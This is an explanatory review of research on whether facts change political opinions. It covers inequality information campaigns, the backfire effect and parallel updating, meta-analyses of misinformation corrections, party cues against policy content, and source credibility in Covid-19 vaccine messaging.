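In *Do People Support Information Campaigns about Inequality?*, Blesse, Lergetporer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,066 German adults between July and September 2025. They asked respondents how information about inequality affects people's support for redistribution. On average, respondents put the chance of no effect at 36 percent. The researchers then told a randomly chosen third of them that the share of null results was 63 percent, the figure from Marino and colleagues. Of those told this figure, 63 percent thought that "no effect" was the most common result, compared with 46 percent of the control group.

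This news had no significant effect on any of three measures of support for such campaigns, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a sizeable one. Support should have fallen if people wanted the campaigns because they expected them to change minds. In the control group, 62 percent wanted the government to provide information about inequality, 74 percent approved of information campaigns in general, and 79 percent gave some money to a research institute that studies inequality when the survey offered them the chance. People seem to have valued information for other purposes. More than 80 percent thought it important for political decisions that the population is informed, and when asked why, about 40 percent gave reasons to do with democracy, such as taking part in it or forming an opinion.

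The survey also shows why a correlation between a belief and an opinion is poor evidence that the belief affects the opinion. People who doubted that campaigns work supported them much less, so a researcher with only the survey answers would have expected new doubts to lower support. Perhaps the doubters were more mistrustful in general, and this led them to give both answers.

Distrust of government is a popular explanation for why information has weak effects on support for redistribution. A person can be outraged to learn that inequality has soared and still oppose a new tax because she expects the government to waste the money. Kuziemko and colleagues thought that low trust explained part of their results, and they found that reminding people of the government's failings reduced support for programmes against poverty. Alesina and colleagues suspected something similar among right-wing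 respondents, who tended to see government as the problem. But an experiment that lowers trust shows only that trust affects opinions on these programmes. To show that distrust blocks the effect of a fact, a researcher would have to raise trust in one group and find that the fact changes opinions more in that group. Distrust also can't explain every null result. In the German experiment, the news about campaigns had similarly little effect on people with different levels of trust.

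People can also draw conclusions from a single fact that have opposite effects on their support for a policy. Someone who learns that aid is only one percent of the budget may be less inclined to cut it because it costs less than she feared. But she may also doubt that such a small sum can achieve much, which would make her more inclined to cut it. If the first conclusion lowers average support for cuts by 3 points and the second raises it by 2, the measured effect is a drop of 1 point, which is smaller than either effect alone.

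Economists have found that information about one thing can also change people's beliefs about another, which they call cross-learning. Haaland and colleagues cite a study in which information about inflation also changed people's expectations of economic growth. They advise researchers to ask about other beliefs that the fact might change. Researchers can also give both groups the same information about the second matter, such as what a typical aid programme achieves, so that only beliefs about cost differ. But people may give each fact less attention when they receive several. Marino and colleagues found that treatments with several pieces of information were less likely to have a significant effect than those with one. Divided attention could explain this, as could facts whose effects cancel out, but the two kinds of treatment may also differ in other ways.

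The last possibility is that the fact has little to do with why people hold the opinion. Opponents of immigration who overestimate the number of immigrants may be worried about wages, crime or the national culture, in which case the correct number doesn't address their concern. A researcher can test this by giving people a different fact about the same subject.

### Facts that do move opinion

In *Labor Market Concerns and Support for Immigration*, Haaland and Roth (2020) showed some American respondents research that had found no harm to the labour market from low-skilled immigrants. Those respondents became 0.171 standard deviations more optimistic about the effect on the labour market and 0.141 standard deviations more supportive of low-skilled immigration, so opinion moved 0.82 times as far as belief. When Hopkins and colleagues instead told people the number of immigrants, belief also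 moved but opinion hardly did. Values, distrust of government and the general difficulty of changing minds about immigration presumably applied in both cases, so the choice of fact is the most likely reason for the difference.

The ratio of 0.82 should be interpreted with some caution. It compares the standard deviations of two different questions, and the research may have softened opinions in other ways, such as by suggesting that respectable experts favour immigration. Respondents might also have guessed what answer the researchers hoped for, although the effect persisted in a later survey whose connection to the first was concealed.

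Evidence that a policy works raises support for it modestly but fairly consistently. Reynolds, Stautz and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, pooled 35 randomized experiments with a total of 30,858 participants. Most of the policies concerned health or the environment, such as taxes on sugary food. Telling people that a policy works raised support by 0.11 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.15), equivalent to a rise from 50 to 54 percent. Telling people that a policy fails or does harm, which ten experiments tested, lowered support by 0.14 standard deviations, equivalent to a fall from 50 to 44 percent.

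Reynolds and colleagues rated 26 of the 35 experiments on effective policies as being at high risk of bias. These ratings probably make the evidence look weaker than it is, because the most common fault was that nobody had shown the question about policy support to be valid and reliable. The other nine experiments had an average effect of 0.12. Some messages also described how serious the problem was, which might have raised support by itself, but the 11 experiments without such extra material also had an average effect of 0.12. The result for failing policies is less certain, because only three of those ten experiments were not rated high risk, and the researchers couldn't distinguish their average effect of −0.08 from zero.

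The "evidence" in these experiments was often just a claim. A message counted as evidence if it said a policy would work, for example that a tax would cut obesity by 1.6 percent, even if it didn't mention any research. Messages had about the same effect whether or not they gave the size of the benefit. People's support depends partly on whether they think a policy works, but they don't seem to need much proof. A false claim might therefore affect support about as much as a true one.

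Facts about who pays or benefits can have much larger effects. The estate tax is the best example. Many people oppose it because they think ordinary families pay it, so learning that hardly any do removes their main objection. Learning that inequality has grown gives them a reason to want something done, but they still have to decide whether taxing estates is the right response.

People also react to news about their own position. For *Biased perceptions of income distribution and preferences for redistribution*, Cruces, Perez-Truglia and Tetaz (2013) surveyed about 1,100 households in Greater Buenos Aires. They asked people to place themselves in the national income distribution, then told a random part of the sample their actual position. Those who had overestimated their position favored more redistribution after learning this. Self-interest is an obvious explanation, since they had learned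 they were more likely to gain from redistribution. They may also have concluded that many other people were better off than they had thought and could afford to pay more.

In the studies that Marino and colleagues reviewed, information about inequality or education was more likely than other information to change preferences for redistribution, and information about poverty or social mobility was less likely to. These categories are very broad, however. Facts about inequality can include both the size of a country's income gap and the tiny number of families who pay a tax. Kuziemko and colleagues found that information about the income gap barely changed policy preferences, while information about how few families pay the tax doubled support for it.

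## Who moves: corrections, motivated reasoning and the search for backfire

In the five-country study of social mobility, the bad news made only people on the left more supportive of redistribution. For decades, many psychologists and political scientists thought that people who dislike a piece of evidence often become more convinced of their original view, rather than just keeping it. Researchers call this movement away from the evidence backfire, or backlash.

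### Why researchers expected backfire

The expectation comes largely from a psychology experiment on the death penalty. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, recruited 48 undergraduates, some who supported capital punishment and some who opposed it. Each student read about two supposed studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. Both sides found the study that agreed with them more convincing. Supporters then reported becoming more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents reported becoming less so.

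The usual explanation is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to protect a conclusion one wants to keep. In two experiments reported in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996), people spent longer examining arguments that contradicted their beliefs, worked harder to refute them, and judged them weaker.

The 1979 experiment is weaker evidence of backfire than its fame suggests, because it relied on the students' own reports of how their views had changed. A supporter who has just found flaws in the other side's study may feel surer and say so, even if she would have chosen the same point on a seven-point scale before and after. The experiment also had no comparison group, since all the students saw the same mixture of evidence.

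Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies and again found polarization in the changes people reported in their views on capital punishment. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, separated people who went from a moderate view to an extreme one from people who went from neutral to moderate. The second group had arguably just worked out what they thought. Some people did go from moderate to extreme after reading mixed evidence, but not often.

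*When Corrections Fail*, a 2010 paper by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, was better evidence because it compared the beliefs of people who had and hadn't read a correction. The pair wrote mock news articles containing misleading claims and added a correction to some copies. According to Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, their best-known result was that conservatives who read that Iraq did not have weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it did. Nyhan and Reifler named this the backfire effect, and it became a popular reason to doubt that fact-checking works.

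### Testing many issues

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested the same kind of correction more widely. In an early version of their work, they showed 8,100 people corrections to politicians' statements on 36 topics. Only the correction about Iraqi weapons backfired, and a simpler wording of it didn't. One such result is unremarkable, because chance alone would make about one of 36 ineffective corrections appear to backfire at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

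The study grew to five experiments with more than 10,000 people and 52 topics. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that liberals responded significantly to the correction on 85 percent of issues, moderates on 96 percent and conservatives on 83 percent. These are percentages of issues, not of people. Responses differed slightly depending on whether the politician shared the respondent's ideology.

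Poor measurement can also produce apparent backfire. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The backfire effect after correcting misinformation is strongly associated with reliability*, compared people who received corrections with a control group that received none, and found that the less reliably a question measured belief, the more backfire appeared. Suppose someone's belief in a myth is really about 5 out of 10, but her answers to a vague question vary between 3 and 7. If she happens to answer 3 before the correction and 6 after it, she will seem more convinced even if the correction did nothing. Anyone who searches through enough vague questions and small groups will find some cases like hers.

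### Randomizing the evidence

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three large experiments, including a new version of the 1979 study. They recorded people's views in a first survey and showed them the evidence in a second, so they could compare how each policy's supporters and opponents responded.

The first experiment surveyed 2,122 Americans about gun control in June 2016, within about two weeks of a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida. Some saw graphs from an invented academic article showing that gun control reduces deaths and assaults, and others saw graphs showing the opposite. The evidence for gun control had no clear effect on anyone. The evidence against it lowered support for stricter laws by 7 percentage points among people who had favoured them, and by a statistically insignificant 3 points among people who had opposed them. Only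 people whose views the evidence contradicted clearly changed their opinions. On a combined measure of four specific gun policies, neither kind of evidence had a detectable effect.

In the second experiment, 1,169 people watched two videos about the minimum wage. The table compares those who saw two videos from the same side with those who saw one from each side, after adjusting for their earlier answers and other traits.

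| | Initial opponents | Moderates | Initial supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred minimum wage, after two videos for an increase | +$0.60 | +$1.51 | +$1.40 |
| Preferred minimum wage, after two videos against | −$0.70 | −$0.93 | −$1.70 |
| Support for an increase (1 to 7), after two videos for | +0.77 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
| Support for an increase (1 to 7), after two videos against | −0.13 | −0.66 | −0.48 |

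Every group moved in the direction of the videos, though a few of the estimates are too uncertain to be firm evidence on their own. Videos against the minimum wage lowered supporters' preferred minimum wage by more than twice as much as opponents'. On the seven-point scale, supporters moved up the least, probably because they averaged 6.34 even after seeing one video from each side and had little room to go higher.

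The third experiment used the materials from the 1979 study with minor updates, but randomly varied the evidence. The 686 participants each read two reports. Each report presented evidence that capital punishment reduces crime, evidence that it increases crime, or inconclusive data. Going from two reports against deterrence to two in favour raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty.

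A more direct test of the 1979 claim compares people who read one report on each side with people who read two inconclusive reports. If the claim were right, supporters and opponents who read the mixed reports should have been more divided. Instead, their belief in deterrence was higher by 0.28 points among supporters and 0.30 among opponents, although only the second difference was statistically significant. Support for the death penalty was also slightly higher, by 0.19 points among supporters and 0.06 among opponents, but neither difference was statistically significant. Mixed evidence therefore seems to have moved both sides slightly in the same direction, if it moved them at all.

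Across the three experiments, 23 of the 24 main estimates for supporters and opponents were in the direction of the evidence. Guess and Coppock warn that some people may still have backfired, since the average can move toward the evidence while some people move away from it. A wider spread of answers after the treatment would be a possible sign of backfire. They found no wider spread for gun control and no convincing evidence of one for capital punishment, but opinions on the minimum wage spread out in one group that saw a video from each side. Backfire could have caused that, but so could some people moving further toward the evidence than others.

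### Parallel updating

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock generalizes this pattern, arguing that people with very different starting views respond to persuasive information by moving in the same direction and by about the same amount, which is known as parallel updating. He distinguishes a strong version, in which the effect is identical for everyone, from a weak one, in which nobody moves in the opposite direction. He accepts that the strong version is false, since a large enough experiment can detect differences such as Democrats moving 3 points and Republicans 5, but he thinks such differences rarely matter politically.

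Coppock's evidence comes from three original experiments, five older ones that he reanalysed and repeated with new participants, and five more that he only reanalysed. The experiment with Rand Paul's flat-tax article is typical. He ran it on about 1,000 Americans recruited online and again on a group of policy professionals, such as congressional staff and journalists. Among people who didn't read the article, Republicans favoured the flat tax more than Democrats did, by more than a point on a seven-point scale in the online sample and by about 2.5 points among the professionals. Reading the article moved both parties between half a point and a full point towards the flat tax in both samples. None of his experiments showed backfire, and he concludes that it is "rare to nonexistent."

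Bayes's rule shows why people can learn from the same evidence and still disagree. A piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how probable it would be if a claim were true divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. The rule multiplies a person's odds by that ratio:

New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose one person thinks a policy has a 20 percent chance of working, and another thinks it has an 80 percent chance. Both read a study with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, meaning that its result is one and a half times as likely if the policy works as if it doesn't.

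- The sceptic starts with odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Her new odds are 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, which is a probability of 0.375/1.375 = 27.3 percent.
- The believer starts with odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4. His new odds are 4 × 1.5 = 6, which is a probability of 6/7 = 85.7 percent.

Both have become more confident that the policy works, and neither has been irrational, but the gap between them has narrowed only from 60 points to 58.4. After ten independent studies of the same strength, the sceptic would be at 93.5 percent and the believer at 99.6, so shared evidence can eventually produce agreement if there is enough of it and it all points the same way.

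That holds for beliefs about facts. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of the book by five political scientists, Andrew Little and James Druckman pointed out that people who agree on the facts may still disagree about policy if they have different values.

### What parallel updating leaves open

Motivated reasoning can make people move too little toward the evidence without making them move away from it, so finding that everyone moves toward the evidence doesn't rule out motivated reasoning.

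Suppose the sceptic from the example dislikes the study and treats its likelihood ratio as 1.2, while the believer likes it and treats the ratio as 1.8. The sceptic's odds rise from 0.25 to 0.3, or 23.1 percent, and the believer's rise from 4 to 7.2, or 87.8 percent. Both have moved in the direction of the evidence, but the gap between them has grown from 60 to 64.7 percentage points. The sceptic would backfire only if she gave the study a ratio below 1, which would mean treating evidence for the policy as evidence against it, rather than simply discounting it.

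Little makes the same point about his own models of motivated reasoning, which often predict a weaker response to information but seldom a reversed one. He suggests that motivated reasoning may explain why people with opposed views don't converge. Druckman adds that Coppock didn't measure people's motives, try to change them, or study how people search for information. Coppock's experiments are therefore good evidence against widespread backfire but much weaker evidence against motivated reasoning.

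A researcher who wants to detect motivated reasoning from the size of people's responses needs to know how far an unbiased person should have moved. This is hard to establish for a factual belief and may not make sense for an attitude, since Bayes's rule applies to probabilities and a rating of the flat tax isn't a probability. Coppock considers the Bayesian picture accurate enough to be useful, because he thinks people differ little in how they interpret a given piece of evidence.

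People can judge unwelcome evidence harshly without being biased. A doctor who has read fifty good trials of a drug should be more suspicious of a new trial that contradicts them than of one that agrees. Like the people in Edwards and Smith's experiments, she would spend longer on the surprising result and find more wrong with it. This would be motivated reasoning only if she did it because she wanted the drug to work.

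Backfire doesn't prove that reasoning is motivated. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a vaccine is dangerous, and an official says it is safe. She believes officials would say this 90 percent of the time if they were hiding a danger, but only 60 percent if there were nothing to hide, because then they might not bother to comment. The statement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 in favour of danger, which raises her estimate of that chance to 27.3 percent. Her view of officials may be unfair, but given that view, she has applied Bayes's rule correctly.

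John Sides, another critic, was troubled by the contrast between these experiments and real politics, where Democrats and Republicans have moved apart on many issues. He found parallel trends on a few, mainly gay rights and the legalization of marijuana. One explanation for the contrast is that people outside experiments don't all see the same evidence. If the believer hears only a study for the policy and the sceptic only an equally strong study against it, his belief rises to 85.7 percent and hers falls to 14.3. The gap widens to 71.4 points even though neither reasons with bias. Another explanation is that political messages usually reveal which side is behind them, whereas Coppock deliberately focused on information without such cues.

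### Correcting a belief and changing an opinion

In Guess and Coppock's death-penalty experiment, supporters and opponents both changed their beliefs about whether executions deter crime by about a point. But *Errata*, a later list of corrections to the paper, recalculated the accompanying change in support for the death penalty as 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents. Perhaps many opponents objected to executions on moral grounds, regardless of whether they deter crime. Motivated reasoning could also explain the difference, but it would have to affect how people used the new belief, since both sides had accepted the evidence to a similar degree.

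Researchers have disagreed about how well corrections change beliefs. PsyPost (2018) describes a meta-analysis of 65 studies with 23,604 participants, covering politics, health, science, marketing and crime, in which corrections had a moderate effect. But Chan and Albarracín (2023), in *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, pooled 205 effect sizes from 60,861 people and concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful. After they fixed some coding errors, the average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.26.

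In *Meaningless Means #4*, the psychologist Simmons (2025) criticized this average for combining two different quantities. The amount by which a correction reduced a false belief counted as positive, and the amount of the false belief that remained afterwards counted as negative. Suppose people rate the claim that eating ants cures Covid at 20 out of 100, raise their rating to 60 after reading a fake study, and lower it to 40 after reading a correction. The correction effect is +20 and the persistence effect is −20, so they average zero, even though the correction undid half of the fake study's effect.

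Simmons estimated the correction and persistence effects separately and got 0.48 and −0.39. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) raised the same objection in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, which appeared in the journal that had published the meta-analysis. They also worried about the meta-analysis's influence, because by their count 18 of 52 papers had cited it as evidence that corrections do little or nothing.

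Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, argued that debunking should mean refuting a false belief, not merely weakening it. On their scale, zero means that the correction removed half of the misinformation's influence. They also had practical reasons for combining the removed and surviving influence in one measure. Only 28 percent of the experiments reported both, and the pattern of published results suggested that researchers had left some unsuccessful corrections unpublished, which would make the correction effect look too large. They also disputed the citation count, finding only six papers that clearly called corrections ineffective.

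Their reply still estimates the correction effect alone at 0.39 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.50. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reran the original analysis and reproduced its main result, but that doesn't show whether the two effects should have been averaged together. Both sides now accept that corrections weaken false beliefs about science but usually don't eliminate them. The size of the effect is less certain, and Simmons advises against citing any of these averages, including his own, because the underlying studies are so different from one another.

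### Who moves furthest

Some differences in how far people move follow directly from how wrong or how unsure they were. At a learning rate of 0.5, someone who guessed that aid takes 25 percent of the budget moves 12 points, and someone who guessed 5 percent moves 2. The study with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 moves an undecided person 10 points, from 50 percent to 60, compared with 7.3 points for the sceptic and 5.7 for the believer, although all three gave the study the same weight. Someone who started at 2 percent would move only to 3, which a survey could easily record as no change.

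The experiments fit this pattern only loosely. In Wood and Porter's study, moderates responded to corrections on more issues than liberals or conservatives did, but in the minimum-wage experiment they weren't consistently the most responsive group. People with extreme views can also have little room to move in one direction because they are already near the end of the opinion scale.

The evidence on political knowledge is contradictory. In an influential 1992 theory, the political scientist John Zaller argued that the least attentive people rarely hear political messages, while the most attentive know enough to resist those they dislike, so people in between change most. In an experiment, everyone receives the message, so the least attentive should change most. But Gilens found the largest effects among people with the most general political knowledge. They may have been better at seeing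 what a fact about crime or aid implied for policy.

Some theories of motivated reasoning predict that knowledgeable people and strong partisans are the most likely to backfire, because they have more counterarguments or more at stake. Guess and Coppock looked for backfire among people with extreme views, people who cared most about the issue, and people of different parties and ideologies. They found slight differences in the size of the effects but no backfire. They didn't compare people by political knowledge, so they left part of the prediction untested.

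### The cases that remain

The backfire result that has held up best concerns vaccines. Guess and Coppock describe a 2014 study by Nyhan, Reifler and others in which correcting the myth that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism lowered the stated intention to vaccinate among people already wary of vaccines. Nyhan and Reifler got a similar result in 2015. People in the 2014 study did accept the correction, so a survey that asked only about the belief would have made the correction look successful. The correction may have lowered intentions by reminding wary parents of their other worries about vaccines.

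Guess and Coppock also cite a 2016 study by Jack Zhou, in which some messages about climate change had the opposite of their intended effect on Republicans. But Zhou was testing different ways of framing the issue, so his result is weaker evidence of how people respond to bare facts.

Researchers have nevertheless become much more skeptical of backlash effects since 2010. Sides says that Coppock's book and a later study that Nyhan and Reifler themselves conducted with Wood and Porter "really tipped the scales against backlash effects." Guess and Coppock still think evidence might drive people apart in bitter disputes where each side routinely insults the other, because people may stop trusting anything from their opponents.

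## Party cues and trusted sources against policy facts

Coppock mostly kept party cues out of his experiments, but people who follow the news usually get facts and cues together. A report on a tax bill gives some idea of what the bill would do and also mentions that Republicans support it and Democrats oppose it. If readers respond only to the parties' positions, better information about the bill won't change many opinions.

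### Shortcut or substitute

A cue can be a sensible shortcut. A woman who has agreed with her party about taxes for twenty years can reasonably expect to agree with it about the next tax bill without reading the bill. Coppock uses the same kind of inference to explain why the progressive at Thanksgiving dinner came to like the border wall slightly less. The progressive concludes that if people like the uncle want a wall, there must be something wrong with it.

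In *Shortcuts versus Encyclopedias* (1994), Arthur Lupia, one of the critics in the tax-cut dispute, studied Californians who had voted on several complicated insurance ballot measures. Voters who knew little about the measures, but knew which ones the insurance industry wanted, voted much like well-informed voters, so knowing the industry's position seemed to work as a shortcut.

A voter might use her party's position to infer what a bill does and then judge it for herself. Another might support whatever her party supports, including a bill she would hate if she read it. Both give the same answer in a survey as long as the party backs the kind of bill it usually backs. To tell them apart, a researcher has to vary the policy facts and the party cue separately, and sometimes make them conflict.

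Suppose 50 percent of a party's voters support a policy they know almost nothing about. Hearing that their leader opposes it lowers support to 40 percent, and reading the facts without the cue raises it to 54. With F = 1 for people who read the facts and C = 1 for people who hear the cue, support in percent is

Support = 50 + 4F − 10C + d(F × C)

The value of d depends on what happens when people get both.

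- If the cue makes people ignore the facts, support stays at 40 percent and d = −4.
- If people count the facts and the cue separately, support is 44 percent and d = 0.
- If the cue was only a stand-in for the facts, people drop it once they have them. Support is then 54 percent and d = 10.

Even the middle result doesn't prove blind loyalty. A short description of a bill leaves out many details, such as how officials would run the programme, and the leader's opposition is some evidence about those details.

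With four equal groups, detecting d takes four times as many people as detecting an equally large average effect of the facts, because the margin of error for d is twice as large.

### Experiments that set cues against content

The most famous evidence that cues replace thought is the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen's *Party Over Policy* (2003), in which liberal and conservative undergraduates read about a welfare policy that was either very generous or very harsh. Among students who heard nothing about the parties, liberals preferred the generous policy and conservatives the harsh one. But students who learned where the parties stood followed their own party almost regardless of the policy's content, so liberals supported harsh welfare rules if Democrats did. They denied that the party had influenced them, though they thought it would influence other people. *Does issue importance attenuate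 partisan cuetaking?* cites this "blindness" alongside a later study by Hill and Huber, in which people shifted their positions after learning how each party had voted in Congress.

Cohen found that the party cue also changed what students assumed the welfare policy would do. They may still have thought about the policy, but read the same rules more charitably when their own party proposed them.

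Bullock (2011), in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, ran two experiments that also varied both a policy's content and the parties' positions on it, but got a very different result. When people had even a modest amount of information about the policy, it affected their attitudes at least as much as the party cues did. The cues also didn't seem to reduce how much people thought about the policy. But Bullock adds that people rarely have even that much information.

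Because Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on many of the same issues, his presidency allowed a different test. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Barber and Pope used his real statements to tell some people that he supported a liberal policy and others that he supported the conservative alternative. If Republicans followed him only because they were conservative, the liberal statements shouldn't have persuaded them. Many adopted his position whether it was liberal or conservative, especially strong Republicans and people who approved of Trump, knew little about politics, or called themselves conservative.

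Barber and Pope conclude that group loyalty motivates opinion more than ideological principle does. Their experiment is good evidence that many people will follow a leader away from their stated ideology, but it didn't vary how much people knew about each policy. A conservative who hears only that Trump wants a higher minimum wage might follow him out of loyalty or assume that he has a good reason. Adding facts about the minimum wage would help separate these explanations.

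Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) came closest to estimating d directly. In *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, they gave about 4,500 Americans arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues, using 48 messages. Some people also learned that their party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, opposed the message's position. The leader's position changed people's attitudes, often by more than the message did. But people who knew the leader's position moved about as far in response to the message as people who didn't, so d was close to zero.

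Rand, in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, adds that this held across issues, demographic groups and types of cue. He says people treat the cue and the argument as separate pieces of evidence. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reproduced the results and found that they held up in several additional checks. That makes an error in the analysis unlikely, but they did not repeat the experiment with new people.

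This result allows for both strong cues and effective facts. In the invented example, support among people who get both is 44 percent, 6 points lower than if they had heard nothing. The facts raise support by 4 points with or without the leader's cue, but a campaigner who looked only at the total might decide that facts are useless against a popular leader.

*Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports that facts made Republicans more confident in the integrity of elections, even though views on elections may be harder to change, since Trump told his supporters for years that the 2020 election had been stolen.

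### Why cues looked overwhelming

The experiments' results differ partly because participants received different amounts of information about the policy. Many studies of party cues describe the policy in a single sentence. If someone knows only that a bill would "reform farm subsidies" and that her party supports it, her party's support is the only useful information she has, so she relies on it. Cohen's students read much more about the policy, so short descriptions can't fully explain his result.

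An experiment described by LSE (2019), the London School of Economics, found that party cues had less influence on opinions about a policy whose ideological direction was obvious than about one whose direction wasn't. The less obvious policy involved a choice between sales and income taxes, and Democrats were willing to follow their party to either side. They became less willing after learning that sales taxes are regressive, meaning that they take a larger share of income from the poor than from the rich, so they had relied on the cue partly because they lacked this information.

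Extreme contrasts can also make cues look stronger than they usually are. If participants read that nearly every Democrat in Congress supports a bill and nearly every Republican opposes it, they get a much clearer cue than most real ones. Democratic support for harsh welfare rules is also surprising. A participant could reasonably suspect that the bill has some redeeming feature the description left out, and so give the cue more weight than she would give routine party support.

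No experiment can establish that party cues are stronger than policy content in general, because the result depends on how far apart the researcher sets the two policies and how united the parties appear to be. Content will hardly matter if two versions of a welfare bill differ by ten dollars a month, but it may matter more than anything else if they differ by a thousand.

### Expertise and shared interest

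A party cue gives people a reason to like or dislike a policy, while the source of a fact gives them a reason to believe or doubt that fact. A credible source has to know the answer and be willing to give it honestly. Listeners can more easily expect honesty from someone who shares their interests.

Bayes's rule shows how these combine. Suppose a listener thinks a policy has a 50 percent chance of working, then hears one of three people say that it works. The probabilities below are invented.

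| Who says the policy works | Chance of saying so if it works | Chance of saying so if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Listener's new belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with nothing to gain | 90% | 30% | 3.00 | 75% |
| Friend who knows little about it | 55% | 45% | 1.22 | 55% |
| Lobbyist paid to promote it | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |

The lobbyist may know more than the expert, but his claim that the policy works is very weak evidence, because he is nearly as likely to make it when the policy fails. An admission that the policy fails would be more informative. On these numbers, he admits failure 10 percent of the time if the policy fails and 5 percent of the time if it works, a ratio of 2 to 1 in favour of failure. His admission would lower the listener's belief that the policy works from 50 percent to 33 percent.

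Trust also affects how much people learn from a number. Suppose a woman guesses that foreign aid takes 20 percent of the budget, give or take 10 points, and then hears that it takes 1 percent. The earlier formula for the learning rate puts her new estimate at 4.8 percent if she thinks the source could be off by 5 points, but at 16.2 percent if she thinks it could be off by 20.

Surveys often find that people who trust a source are more persuaded by it, but that doesn't show that trust caused the difference, because people tend to trust sources that already agree with them. A better test is to give everyone the same message and randomly vary who it seems to come from.

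In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students identical articles but attributed them either to sources the students would find credible or to ones they would not. For example, they attributed an article about nuclear-powered submarines either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Immediately afterwards, the net share of students who had moved toward the article's conclusion was about 23 percent with the credible sources and 7 percent with the others. The students learned the facts equally well whichever source was named, so a quiz on the content would not have detected the source's effect.

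People's trust in *Pravda* and in Oppenheimer differs greatly. When people trust all the sources about equally, changing which one is named may have very little effect, as researchers found during the Covid-19 pandemic.

### Endorsements and information about Covid-19

*Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports ten experiments with 85,191 American survey respondents, conducted between 2020 and 2022. Some messages said a well-known person endorsed the Covid-19 vaccine, while others gave official guidance or facts about the disease and the vaccines. The table shows the main effects on what people said they would do or supported. The CDC is the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public-health agency, and Anthony Fauci was the government's best-known infectious-disease expert at the time.

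| Message | Who received it | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Trump endorses the vaccine, October 2020 | All adults | −9.2 |
| Fauci endorses it, October 2020 | All adults | +5.5 |
| Biden endorses it, spring 2021 | Unvaccinated adults | −9.7 |
| Obama endorses it, spring 2021 | Unvaccinated adults | −10.9 |
| CDC recommends masks only for the unvaccinated, June 2021 | All adults | +6.0 |
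| CDC recommends masks for everyone, September 2021 | All adults | +1.5 |
| Facts about how contagious the virus is, September 2021 (two experiments) | Unvaccinated adults | −1.0 and +1.6 (neither significant) |
| Warning of a winter surge and facts about boosters, autumn 2022 | Vaccinated adults without a booster | +8.3 |
| The same, about boosters for their children | Adults with vaccinated children at home | +16.2 |
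| The same, about a first vaccine for their children | Adults with unvaccinated children at home | +5.7 (not significant) |

Only Trump's endorsement clearly divided the parties, making Democrats less willing to be vaccinated and strong Republicans more willing. Adding Fauci's endorsement to Trump's cancelled both this division and the average drop in willingness.

The endorsements by Biden and Obama lowered intentions to get vaccinated even among unvaccinated Democrats, which is harder to explain. Baxter-King and colleagues suggest that Democrats who were still unvaccinated may have had weak ties to the party, or may have taken any endorsement as a sign that something was wrong with the vaccine.

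The guidance and the facts either moved both parties in the same direction or moved neither, which fits parallel updating. But the evidence that they moved both parties by the same amount is weaker. In two of the five information experiments, the researchers couldn't rule out a 10-point difference between the parties, which is larger than most of the effects in the table.

Endorsements and information also had different effects partly because they were tested on different people. The most successful facts were tested on people who had already chosen to be vaccinated and only had to decide about a booster. Biden's and Obama's endorsements were tested on people who were unvaccinated in spring 2021, though 79 percent of the Democrats among them and 45 percent of the Republicans said they were likely to get the vaccine. The facts that failed were tested on people who were still unvaccinated that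 September, a smaller group that was harder to persuade.

The successful information also cited sources. The booster message said that "doctors and researchers" were warning of a surge and that the CDC recommended vaccines and boosters as the best protection. The mask guidance was even closer to an endorsement, since it consisted only of the words "Following CDC recommendations" added to one of the possible answers. The experiments therefore suggest that health authorities are safer messengers than politicians, but they don't really show that information works and endorsements don't.

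One experiment did vary the source of the facts. Unvaccinated people imagined hearing about the virus from a friend, their doctor or the CDC, and the source made no detectable difference. But the detailed facts had no significant effect whichever source they came from, so there was little effect for a better source to increase. The experiment also had no group that heard the facts without a named source, or from a politician.

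### Naming a source in an information treatment

Naming the CDC as the source of a fact in a survey may make people more likely to believe it. It may also suggest which side to take or which answer the researcher considers correct. Messages about scientific consensus combine these effects by design, because the fact they convey is that experts hold a certain view.

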